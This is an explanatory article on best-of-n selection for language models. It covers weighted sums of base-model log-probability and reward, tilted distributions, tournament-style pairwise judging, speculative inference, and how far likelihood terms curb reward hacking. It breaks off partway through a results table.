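# Combining base model likelihood and learned preferences in best-of-n selection

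## What is best-of-n selection, and what can the choice rest on?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The model generates n answers to one prompt, a selection rule picks one, and the user sees only that one. Developers use the method for mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, and for open-ended requests, where quality is a matter of preference. The benefit depends on the selection rule, because an excellent answer among the n doesn't help the user if the rule picks a different one.

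The model that generates the answers is called the base model or, in many papers, the reference model. Here, "base" usually means a model that has already had some fine-tuning on example answers, not one that has only been pretrained.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the usual version of best-of-n selection as a short algorithm. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, illustrate their own method with a problem from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament that also works as an example here: in how many ways can the numbers 1 to 7 be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations and reflections as different? The answer is 56. With n = 8, the usual algorithm runs on this problem as follows.

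1. The base model receives the prompt eight times and writes eight answers independently. Random sampling makes them differ. Suppose that some arrive at 56 and others at 8, a wrong answer that comes from fixing the 7 in one place and forgetting the other six places it could occupy.
2. A reward model, a separate network with training on human preferences, gives each answer a number.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest number and discards the other seven.

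The number in step 2 could instead be the probability the base model assigns to each answer, or some mixture of that probability and the reward. A program can also do without numbers and compare the answers in pairs.

### What the base model's probabilities measure

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

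log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the answer's log-probability, or log-likelihood. It costs almost nothing to obtain, because the base model computes the terms while it writes.

No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum exceeds 0, and every further token can only lower the total or leave it where it was. At an average of −0.4 per token, an answer of 100 tokens totals −40 and an answer of 300 tokens totals −120. Ranking by the total therefore leans towards short answers, whatever their merit. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does, and so to compare averages. (Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the negative average, so the lowest perplexity and the highest average pick out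 the same answer.)

Dividing by length can also reverse the ranking of two texts, because the total measures the whole answer and the average measures its typical token. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the token scores of individual reasoning steps. One step of 8 tokens, "But again, only some cases are covered", averages −2.15, while a step of 67 tokens that also opens with "But again" averages −0.41. Their totals are about −17 and −27, so the short step has the better total but the long step has the better average. The paper's explanation is that the first token of a step is improbable (−6.69 in the short step) because the reasoning could go several ways at that point, and a long step averages that low score with many higher ones.

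They then ranked 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems, written by four different models, and found that selection by average log-probability consistently favoured solutions with longer steps. Within one model's output, the average rose with the length of the solution because later tokens are easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) also measured a rise of about 0.15 per ten tokens after the twentieth position. Across the whole pool, however, the selected solutions were shorter, at roughly 9,800 tokens against 15,400, because the models that wrote longer steps also wrote shorter solutions. *LBR* (2026), which studies language models that recommend items, reports that length normalisation can favour longer items and even reduce accuracy, because it treats every token as equally informative. So neither the total nor the average is neutral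 about length, but the total is the logarithm of an actual probability, which the theory of the tilted distribution (the base model's distribution reweighted by reward) requires.

A more serious limitation is that a probable response is not necessarily a good one. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on fairly hard competition mathematics. Perplexity did not clearly separate correct responses from incorrect ones, and it disproportionately favoured responses that gave no answer. This result covers one model on one benchmark, but it is enough to rule out treating log-probability as a stand-in for correctness.

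### Learned preferences: scores and judges

A reward model starts from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers then fit a network whose scores account for those choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present in a survey for statisticians:

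P(i beats j) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

Here r_i and r_j are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers typically build the network by replacing the token-prediction layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. Training maximises the average of log sigmoid(r_w − r_l) over the recorded comparisons, where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the other. Each comparison raises r_w relative to r_l, and the effect is strongest when the network currently scores the two answers in the wrong order.

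This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the training objective unchanged. The added constant can even vary from one prompt to the next, because both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt. A score of 3 on a cookery question and a score of 1 on a geometry question therefore do not show that the cookery answer is better. This does not affect best-of-n, since all eight candidates answer the same prompt and share the same constant. Under the model, each extra unit of difference between two answers' scores multiplies the higher-scoring answer's odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

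Once trained, the reward model scores each answer on its own, even though it learned from pairs. These pointwise scores impose a structure that real preferences may lack. Suppose people prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1. Bradley-Terry scores then force odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, even if people actually prefer C to A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Developers fit the model whether or not this condition holds. More importantly for selection, the paper also states that a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers satisfies the condition, so the scores include it, and an answer can outscore a better one because of its format.

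A pairwise judge is a model, often a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt, that reads two candidates together and picks the better one. Guan and Du also let it return "no preference", because two answers may be equally right or equally wrong and a forced choice would only add noise. Reading both at once is meant to draw attention to where they differ. In their illustration, five judge prompts, each limited to one aspect of quality, compare a solution ending in 8 with one ending in 56. Four of the prompts favor 56, and the fifth, which checks units, returns no preference. One example proves little, but it makes the mechanism plausible, because the first solution's mistake about rotations is easy to overlook when read alone and hard to miss next to a solution that multiplies by 7.

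A judge's verdict can depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt. Guan and Du ask the judge to compare each pair twice, once in each order. They keep the preference if the two replies agree and choose at random if they do not. Because a judge gives verdicts rather than scores, it can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why one signal may not be enough

The reward model only approximates the gold reward, the quality that developers care about. Reward hacking is the selection of answers that score high on the reward model but are worse by the gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues define it as occurring when strengthening selection past some threshold lowers the expected gold reward but still raises the expected score on the reward model.

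Choosing the highest score favors answers whose scores overestimate their gold reward. If each score is gold reward plus an error, the top-scoring answer is good, or lucky in its error, or both, and the larger the pool, the more luck it has probably had. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. If gold reward and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 8 answers has an average score of about 2.0, of which 1.0 is error. For the best of 64, the figures are 3.3 and 1.7. Additional samples also bring diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. In this example, the first seven extra answers raise the average top score by 2.0, and the next 56 add only 1.3.

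In that case, the winner's score is too high, but the gold reward still rises with n, so overestimation alone does not amount to reward hacking. The gold reward falls only if the very highest scores come disproportionately from bad answers, and a few such answers can be enough. Suppose 2% of the base model's answers are poor but contain a feature that the reward model greatly overrates, so that one of them wins whenever any are in the pool. A pool of 8 includes at least one of them 15% of the time, and a pool of 64 includes one 73% of the time. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier observation of such a decline, in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when the preference labels had 25% noise.

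A second signal can help because an answer that wins through a quirk of the reward model need not be probable under the base model. If it is improbable, log-probability can count against it. How much this helps depends on whether the two signals err on the same answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) works out an idealised case with two possible answers and normally distributed evidence. By its formula, if each signal alone picks the right answer 84% of the time, the best combination is right 92% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 88% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Reward models usually start out as language models, so complete independence is unlikely, and the results of Kang and colleagues suggest that log-probability is often much the weaker signal.

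### Three procedures

The simplest way to use both signals is a weighted sum. For each candidate, the program adds the reward to a multiple of the log-probability, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

A round robin compares every pair of candidates, which takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, or 28 for eight candidates. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) analyses a version in which the winner of each match gets one point and the program returns a candidate with the most points.

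A single-elimination bracket pairs the candidates off and removes the loser of each match. Eight candidates take seven matches (four, then two, then one), because each match removes one candidate and only one is left at the end. At n = 64, scoring each candidate separately takes 64 scores, a round robin takes 2,016 matches, and a bracket takes 63.

A match can take several calls to a model. With five judge prompts, each asked with the candidates in both orders, a bracket of eight takes 70 calls and a round robin takes 280. The bracket takes longer, though, because its rounds must run one after another, while all 28 matches of a round robin can run at once. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a league as a middle option, in which each candidate meets a fixed number of random opponents and the one with the highest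 average win rate wins.

Three terms from voting theory describe patterns in a set of match results. A diagram can show the competitors as points, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each match. In an example with four competitors, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate. This diagram has none, since A, B and C have each lost once. If the arrow between C and A were reversed, A would be a Condorcet winner. Winning depends on the judge's verdicts, not the gold reward, so a candidate that fools the judge in every match is also a Condorcet winner.

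A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats. In the original diagram, A, B and C score 2 each and D scores 0, so a round robin ends in a three-way tie. With the arrow reversed, the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The top cycle is the smallest set of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the set. Originally it consists of A, B and C. A and B alone don't qualify, because C is outside that set and beats A. When A is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only A.

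The candidate with the highest Copeland score is always in the top cycle. If k candidates lie outside the top cycle, every member beats all k of them, while an outsider can beat at most the k − 1 other outsiders. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* applies the same argument to right and wrong answers. Suppose three of the eight solutions to the circle problem give the right answer, 56, and five give 8, and the judge is correct whenever it compares a right solution with a wrong one. Every right solution then scores at least 5 points and every wrong one at most 4, so the round robin returns a right solution regardless of how the judge decides the other 13 matches.

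## What does a weighted sum of log-probability and reward select?

The weighted sum gives a candidate y the score w log p(y) + r(y), where p(y) is the candidate's probability under the base model, r(y) is its reward and w is a weight the developer chooses. All candidates answer the same prompt, so the notation omits it. The formula follows from a trade-off between increasing reward and staying close to the base model, and the derivation gives w a definite meaning. It also shows that the base model still has a good deal of influence at w = 0, because it generated the candidates.

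### The tilted distribution

Suppose a developer could replace the base model with any distribution π over answers. If only the average reward counted, the best π would always return the answer with the highest reward, even one that owes its reward to a quirk of the reward model. The usual objective therefore charges for moving away from the base model:

E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ p)

Here E_π is the average over answers drawn from π, and β is a positive number; the larger it is, the cheaper it is to move away. The charge depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

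KL(π ‖ p) = E_π[log π(y) − log p(y)]

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, derive the best π line by line, and the algebra is short. Multiplying the objective by β doesn't change which π is best, and it turns the objective into a single average:

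E_π[β r(y) + log p(y) − log π(y)]

Now define a distribution

π*(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(β r(y)) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then β r(y) + log p(y) equals log π*(y) + log Z, and the objective becomes log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never below zero, so the maximum lies at π = π*. This is the tilted distribution. (Some papers write the penalty as β times the divergence, and their β is then the inverse of this one.)

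In the circle problem, suppose the base model answers 8 (wrong) 90% of the time and 56 (right) 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the 10% by e², about 7.4, and leaves the 90% unchanged. After rescaling, the probability of 56 is 45%, and with β = 2 it is 86%.

Wang and colleagues, in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the objective by treating log-probability as a further kind of reward. They maximise

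E_π[β r(y) + (α − 1) log p(y)] − KL(π ‖ p)

and the same algebra leads to

π*(y) = p(y)^α exp(β r(y)) / C

where C again makes the probabilities add up to 1. They call this the tempered and tilted distribution, because α acts as an inverse temperature on the base model. Setting α = 1 gives back the tilted distribution. Larger values sharpen the base model's preferences, α = 0 ignores them, and negative values favour answers that the base model finds improbable. In the circle example with β = 1, the right answer has a probability of 88% at α = 0, 45% at α = 1 and 8% at α = 2. Sharpening hurts here because the base model prefers the wrong answer, and it would help on a problem where the base model leans the right way.

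### The same formula as a pool of two opinions

A reward r can also define a probability distribution q(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, q(a) / (q(a) + q(b)) is the probability that people prefer a to b, so Jiao and colleagues call q the human preference distribution. Bradley-Terry training determines r only up to an additive constant, which cancels when q is normalized. The tempered and tilted distribution is proportional to p(y)^α q(y)^β.

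Statisticians call this expression a logarithmic opinion pool. It merges the forecasts of several experts by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power. A linear pool instead averages the probabilities. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) compares the two. Suppose one expert gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the answer about 0.25, while the logarithmic pool gives it the square root of the product, about 0.007 before rescaling. A low probability from either expert can therefore nearly rule out an answer in the logarithmic pool.

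The powers in such a pool conventionally sum to 1. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under this condition, the pool is the distribution π that minimizes the weighted sum of the divergences KL(π ‖ p) and KL(π ‖ q). In that sense it is a compromise between p and q. The tilted distribution with β = 1 breaks the condition because its powers are both 1. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that when two experts agree completely, a pool with powers of one half returns their shared opinion, but the product with both powers equal to 1 returns something more extreme. If both experts give 56 a probability of 90%, the pool also gives it 90%, while the product gives it 98.8%.

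The 98.8% figure is correct if the two opinions rest on independent evidence and neither answer was favoured at the outset, because Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds, giving 9 × 9 = 81 to 1. If both experts learned from the same material, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer should stay at 90%. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves a version of this for numerical estimates elicited from language models. Pooling with unit powers is exactly right when the errors are independent, but if all the estimates share a bias, the pooled distribution narrows around a wrong value as more are added. A base model and a reward model usually fall between these extremes.

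*Information from coincidences* (2026) describes a related property of pools whose powers sum to 1. If every expert receives the same new evidence, updating the experts before pooling gives the same result as updating the pool afterwards. With powers of 1 and 1 the results differ, because the likelihood of that evidence is squared in the product when both experts update first.

Wang and colleagues let the powers α and β be any real numbers and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. Doubling both powers keeps the answers in the same order but puts more probability on the highest-ranked ones. A negative power reverses an expert's ranking, which makes sense if the expert is reliably wrong. Treating the weighted sum as an opinion pool doesn't determine the right powers, so Wang and colleagues fit them to a small set of problems with known answers.

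### Counting the base model twice

No program can sum over every possible answer to find Z, so developers can't sample from the tilted distribution directly. They can only draw candidates from the base model and choose among them, which changes how much weight log p should get.

Suppose a program draws 1,000 answers to the circle problem from the base model above, and 900 end in 8 and 100 in 56. If it picks one answer at random, with chances proportional to exp(r), the 900 have a combined weight of 900 and the 100 have a combined weight of 739. The probability of returning 56 is therefore 45%, which matches the tilted distribution. The selection rule doesn't use p, but p still affects the result because the base model produced nine times as many copies of the wrong answer, 8.

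If the program now adds log p to the score, it multiplies each copy's weight by the base model's probability a second time. The totals become 810 and 74, and the probability of 56 falls to 8%, the figure for α = 2. To aim at p^α exp(βr), the rule should therefore score candidates by

(α − 1) log p(y) + β r(y)

Dividing by β gives the weighted sum from the start of the section, with w = (α − 1)/β. A weight of zero corresponds to α = 1, and a positive weight to a sharper base model than the one that generated the candidates. Removing the base model's influence entirely requires a negative weight, w = −1/β.

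A developer may have good reason to set α = 2, which gives the base model's preferences more weight than ordinary sampling does. But it is a mistake to add log p in the belief that this produces the ordinary tilted distribution. A subtler form of double counting arises when the reward largely repeats information already in the base model's probabilities. In the extreme case where the preference distribution q equals p, Jiao and colleagues show that selecting by reward alone approaches p raised to the power 1 + β (in the notation used here). With β = 1 that is p squared, even though the score contains no likelihood term.

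This argument applies to sampling from the tilted distribution. Someone who instead wants the distribution's single most probable answer, and has a list of candidates to search, should maximise log p + βr with log p at full weight, even though the same score can be wrong for sampling. How often the base model produces an answer then affects only whether the answer gets onto the list.

### Drawing in proportion, or taking the maximum

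The rule that picks candidate i with probability exp(β r_i) divided by the sum of exp(β r_j) over the pool is called soft best-of-n. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced it and measured how far its output lies from the tilted distribution. The divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they prove that no better rate is possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

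sinh²(β/2) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. With β = 1 and eight candidates the limit is 0.03 nats, a very close match. With β = 5 it is 4.6 nats, which guarantees almost nothing, and about a thousand candidates would be needed to bring it back to 0.03. Strong tilting is demanding because it puts most of the probability on answers that the base model rarely writes, and a small pool may not contain any of them. Wang and colleagues carry the 1/n rate over to the tempered distribution by putting (α − 1) log p + βr in place of the reward.

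As β grows, the soft rule approaches plain best-of-n, which picks the sample with the highest reward. Plain best-of-n doesn't in general approximate any tilted distribution. Verdun and colleagues plot a case with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-8 returns them with probabilities of about 10%, 56% and 34%. Tilting matches the ratio of the second probability to the first only with β near 21, and the ratio of the third to the first only with β near 5. No single β fits both because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while tilting uses their sizes.

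There is still a limit on how far plain best-of-n can move from the base model. The literature long used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If u is the share of the base model's output that scores below a given answer, then u has density 1 for a single draw and n uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n independent draws. The average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.20 nats at n = 8 and 3.17 nats at n = 64.

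*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound, because it ignores the chance of drawing the same answer more than once. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-answer case above, the true divergence for best-of-8 is 1.02 nats, compared with the bound of 1.20. If no answer has a probability above δ, the bound overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is practically exact for long answers, whose individual probabilities are tiny. The bound holds for any function that scores candidates one at a time, so adding log p to the reward changes which answers become more likely but leaves the bound at 1.20.

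### Four candidates

An example with four candidates shows how these rules differ. The last two columns give each candidate's chance of being selected under soft selection with β = 1.

| Candidate | log p | Reward | Chance at w = 0 | Chance at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | 1.0 | 5% | 95% |
| B | −44 | 2.0 | 14% | 5% |
| C | −52 | 3.5 | 63% | under 0.1% |
| D | −48 | 2.2 | 17% | 0.1% |

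The rule selects the candidate with the highest w log p + r. At w = 0, only reward counts, so it selects C. B's log-probability is 8 higher than C's and its reward is 1.5 lower, so B scores higher than C when w exceeds 1.5/8 = 0.1875. A's log-probability is 4 higher than B's and its reward is 1 lower, so A is selected at every weight above 0.25.

D never wins, although no other candidate beats it on both signals, since A and B have lower rewards and C has a lower log-probability. On a graph of reward against log p, D lies below the straight line from B to C, which has a reward of 2.75 at D's log-probability, while D has only 2.2. A weighted sum with a positive weight can pick only points on the upper outer edge of such a graph, so a balanced candidate loses whenever it lies below the line between two more extreme ones. A rule of another form can pick D, such as "the highest reward among candidates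 with log p above −50". Soft selection can also pick D at every weight, though at w = 1 the probability is one in a thousand.

The last two columns show the size of the double-counting effect. With w = 0, the program samples towards α = 1, and C is the most likely result at 63%. With w = 1, it samples towards α = 2, and A is the most likely at 95%. Because the log-probabilities span 12 units and the rewards only 2.5, a developer who adds log p as a modest precaution in effect lets the base model's likelihoods determine the result.

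Soft and hard selection can also differ when they use the same score. At w = 0.2, B has the highest total, but the totals are so close (−6.8 for B, −6.9 for C, −7.0 for A and −7.4 for D) that soft selection chooses B with a probability of only 31%. Multiplying every score by 10 raises this to 66% and does not change the hard choice. Hard selection depends only on the ratio of the two weights, while soft selection also depends on their overall scale.

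### Units and length

The right weight depends on the units of the reward. A Bradley-Terry reward has the same unit as log p, because adding one point to an answer's score on either multiplies its odds against another answer by e. Many reward models use another scale, such as 0 to 1. Multiplying all four rewards by 10 would move the crossing points from 0.1875 and 0.25 to 1.875 and 2.5, so a weight tuned for one reward model has to be retuned for another. Even when the units match, the right weight also depends on which signal is more reliable.

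A common remedy is to divide each signal by its standard deviation within the pool. Adding the two standardised signals with equal weight amounts to w = 0.20 in the example, which selects B. The effective weight then varies between prompts. If the candidates have nearly equal rewards, standardising magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences.

The total log-probability also depends on length. Suppose the four answers have 100, 110, 130 and 120 tokens. Each then averages −0.4 per token, so their log p values differ only because their lengths do, and w log p is a length penalty of 0.4w per token. Dividing log p by length makes the likelihood terms equal, so C wins at any weight.

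Using the average log-probability per token in the selection score, instead of the total log p, changes the power to which p is raised. The sampling step still applies the total, so the power for an answer of L tokens becomes 1 + (α − 1)/L. At α = 2 and 200 tokens, that is 1.005 rather than 2. Wang and colleagues use averages in their mathematics experiment to avoid length bias, so their guarantee for soft selection doesn't strictly cover that experiment. The method may still work well, but its weights no longer have the meaning that the formula gives them.

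### Combining ranks

Another way round the problem of units is to discard the scores and keep only the order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Retrievers Need Verifiers*, do this in a recommender system at Meta, where one model proposes items and another scores them by log-likelihood. They chose ranks because the two scores have different units. Their formula, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each item

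1/(60 + rank₁) + v/(60 + rank₂)

where rank₁ and rank₂ are its positions in the two lists and v is a weight. Nobody has to calibrate one score against the other, and a single absurdly high score can do no more damage than a first place.

The four candidates rank A, B, D, C by log-probability and C, D, B, A by reward. Each candidate's two ranks add up to 5, so a plain sum of ranks can't separate them. Reciprocal ranks with v = 1 put A and C in a tie for first place, because the formula scores one very good position slightly higher than two middling ones. C wins with more weight on the reward list, A wins with less, and B doesn't win at any weight. The weighted sum chose B over a range of weights because it takes account of how much reward B gains over A and how little log-probability it loses, which the ranks leave out.

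With ranks, C's lead of 1.3 over D in reward counts the same as D's lead of 0.2 over B. Raising C's reward from 3.5 to 35 would change nothing. Ranks also depend on which other candidates are present, so adding an answer that falls between two others in one list can change their relative standing. Plain best-of-n with a single score loses nothing by using ranks, because only the top candidate matters. But when two signals disagree, ranks omit the size of the gap in each signal, which the program needs to decide between them.

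### Candidates from another model

So far the candidates have come from the base model itself. If they come from a different distribution s(y), each copy arrives with a weight of s instead of p, and the selection score has to make up the difference:

α log p(y) − log s(y) + β r(y)

With s = p, this reduces to the earlier formula. With α = 1 and a different s, the likelihood term log p − log s remains, which is the log of the ratio of the base model's probability to the other model's. If the other model writes an answer twice as often as the base model would, this term halves the answer's weight. Without it, the program would sample towards s(y) exp(β r(y)), which is the other model's distribution tilted by reward, instead of the base model's.

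Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use this correction to save computing time. A small draft model writes the candidates and a larger base model only checks them, which is much faster than writing, because it can score all the tokens of a finished text at once. Their method builds a solution one reasoning step at a time:

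1. The draft model writes n versions of the next step.
2. A reward model gives each version a score r between 0 and 1, and both language models supply its log-probability.
3. The program computes a tilted reward, r + (1/β)(log p − log s), and picks a version by soft selection on it.
4. If the tilted reward of the chosen version is at least 0.5, the step stands. Otherwise the base model writes n new versions, and the program picks one by soft selection on r alone.

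The likelihood term belongs in step 3 but not in step 4, because the base model generates the candidates in step 4.

With β set to 20, a full point of reward offsets 20 nats of log ratio. In one worked problem, the draft model rounds 233/43 to 5.5, when the value is about 5.42. The reward model gives this step 0.998, but its tilted reward is only 0.148. The difference implies a log ratio of −17, meaning that the base model assigns the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the draft model does. The program rejects the step, the base model writes 5.4186, and the solution is correct. But in another example, the program rejects correct steps because the base model would have worded them differently. This is to be expected, since the log ratio depends on wording as well as content.

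They tested two pairs of models on five benchmarks, four of them mathematical, and average accuracy at n = 16 was as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, draft model only | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| Guided Speculative Inference | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Soft best-of-n, base model only | 62.1% | 69.4% |

The likelihood term doesn't account for all of the clear gain over the draft model, because the base model also rewrites rejected steps, which make up 8.5% of steps with the Qwen3 pair. An earlier method with a similar fallback judges steps by the raw reward. With the same pair, it reaches 60.9% and uses the base model for under 2% of steps. The tilted reward therefore seems to help partly by detecting when the draft model needs replacing. When Geuter and colleagues ran their method without the fallback, it did worse than the full version,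 but the gap narrowed as n grew.

The correction can only reweight what the draft model writes, so if the draft model almost never produces a step that the base model favours, a pool of 16 will usually not contain it. Geuter and colleagues prove that their selection, before any fallback, comes within a chosen distance of the tilted distribution once n is large enough. The required n rises with the mismatch between the models and exponentially with β. In their example, β = 1 and 201 candidates suffice for a divergence of 0.1 nats. With the same mismatch and β = 20, the value used in their experiments, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ candidates. They advise against using it to choose n, and the evidence for their settings is the measured accuracy.

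The same correction matters even without a draft model. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which sharpens each token's distribution, so the candidates come from a sharper distribution than p, the model's distribution at temperature 1. Selecting by reward alone tilts that sharper distribution. To tilt p instead, developers have to include log p − log s in the score, with s computed at the sampling temperature.

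## Does keeping log-probability in the score prevent reward hacking?

Developers add w log p(y) to the reward so that an answer with an inflated reward won't be selected if the base model gives it a very low probability. In published tests on open-ended requests, this has rarely improved on plain best-of-n and has often done worse. Likelihood has been more useful in multiple-choice questions and mathematics, where it is a better predictor of whether an answer is right.

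### The weighted sum as a worst case

Ichihara and colleagues justify the likelihood term as protection against errors in the reward. Imagine an opponent who can lower the reward of each answer y by an amount Δ(y), subject to a budget:

Σ p(y) exp(Δ(y)/w) ≤ 1

The tilted distribution, which maximises E_π[r(y)] − w KL(π ‖ p), has the highest average reward after the opponent's worst attack.

For a single answer, the calculation is short. The opponent can spend almost the entire budget on y by raising the rewards of all other answers, which leaves p(y) exp(Δ(y)/w) ≤ 1. The largest possible reduction is therefore w log(1/p(y)), and the reward that survives it is

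r(y) − w log(1/p(y)) = r(y) + w log p(y)

So the weighted sum ranks answers by their worst-case reward. In the earlier example with four candidates and w = 0.2, the opponent can take 10.4 points from C and 8.8 from B. C's reward of 3.5 falls to −6.9 and B's reward of 2.0 falls to −6.8, so B wins.

A developer who adds the term therefore assumes that the reward may be further off for an answer with a lower log-probability. That is plausible for strange texts unlike anything in the reward model's training data. But long answers also have low log-probabilities, so the rule allows for a larger error in a 300-token answer than in a 100-token one, even if the reward model is equally accurate on both.

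An unusual kind of answer is also hard to detect from the log-probability of one text. Suppose again that 2% of the base model's answers contain a feature that the reward model overrates. If these answers vary in wording as much as the others do, the rarity of the feature lowers their log-probability by only log(98/2), or 3.9 nats. The log-probabilities of ordinary answers differ from one another by far more. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to a question about actors who started on Broadway. The divergence for each answer, which equals −log p(y), ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a standard deviation of 1,039.

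### Regularized Best-of-N

Jinnai and colleagues tested the weighted sum as one of two variants of Regularized Best-of-N. This variant subtracts w times a KL divergence from the reward. A rule that always returns y has a KL divergence of −log p(y) from the base model, so the score is the reward plus w log p(y), which is the weighted sum.

The other variant replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between texts. Moving it between similar texts is cheap. If all the probability starts on y, the only way to reproduce the pool is to move a share of 1/n to each sample, so the distance is the average dissimilarity between y and the samples. The rule becomes

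r(y) + w × (average similarity between y and the n samples)

The paper measures similarity with a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If w, the weight on similarity, is very large, the reward no longer matters and the rule returns the answer that most resembles the others. This is an older method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, so the paper calls its combination with best-of-n MBR-BoN.

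Both variants favour answers close to the base model's usual output, but they define closeness differently. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" can have quite different probabilities because they are different strings, but their vectors are nearly the same. In the paper, average similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with distance from the centre of the samples in this vector space, as a measure of closeness should. The correlation for log-probability was only 0.08.

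The main experiments used general instructions from AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of dialogues with human preferences. A fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters generated up to 128 answers to each prompt. Three fairly weak reward models (SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST) each served as the selector, and a stronger one, Eurus-RM-7B, provided the gold reward. The rank correlation between selector and gold reward was only 0.32 to 0.40 on AlpacaFarm, so there was ample opportunity for reward hacking. Jinnai and colleagues tuned w on 1,000 separate prompts per dataset.

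The similarity variant beat plain best-of-n in most settings. On AlpacaFarm, the KL variant gave a marginal gain overall but no improvement in most cases.

The similarity term helped more when the reward model was worse. It helped little or not at all when SHP-Large selected the answers and SHP-XL, a closely related model, supplied the gold reward. Another test used reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons labelled in the same way as the gold model's data. With 4,000, the similarity variant only matched plain best-of-n. However, the term added only about 2 seconds to the 134 seconds needed to generate 128 answers, and ten prompts were enough to find a weight that beat plain best-of-n.

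### The second evaluation

Ichihara and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the first paper, repeated the comparison with five reward models on the same three datasets, for a total of 15 settings. They also added three rules. One penalises short answers. The other two, stochastic versions of the KL and Wasserstein rules, draw a candidate from an optimised distribution instead of always taking the top-scoring one.

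The table shows how often each rule's answer beat the answer from plain best-of-128, according to Eurus-RM-7B, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Rule | Lowest and highest win rate | Settings above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| KL: r + w log p | 13.9% to 50.0% | 0 of 15 |
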